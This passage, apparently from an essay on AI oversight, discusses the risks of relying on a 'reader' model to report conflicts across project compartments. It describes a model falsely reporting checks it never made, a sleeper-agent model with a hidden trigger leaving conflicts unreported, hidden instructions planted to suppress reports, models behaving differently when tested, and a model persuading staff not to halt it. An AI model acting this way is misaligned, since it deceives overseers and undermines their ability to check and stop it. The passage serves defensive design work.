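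The project would also have to trust the reader. If the reader were the project's newest model, it might have the same fault it was supposed to find. The grader in the invented example rewarded answers that claimed to have checked something, so a reader trained with it might report that it had compared every file when it had not. An older model from another developer would be less likely to have the same fault, but it might also understand less of what it read.

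Deliberate deception would be worse than a shared fault. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers built models that inserted security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A reader with such a hidden trigger could leave certain conflicts unreported, and the limit on its messages would not prevent this. An insider could also try to suppress its reports by hiding instructions in a file it would read.

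The project could test the reader by planting known conflicts in different compartments and counting how many it reported. This would give a fair estimate of its honest mistakes but weaker evidence against deception because, as Hastings-Woodhouse warns, some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. She would also keep the employee who carries out an emergency halt from talking to the model, in case it persuaded them not to act. Limiting the reader to short warnings in a fixed form would give it less opportunity to persuade anyone, but would also make it harder for reviewers to tell why it had reported nothing.
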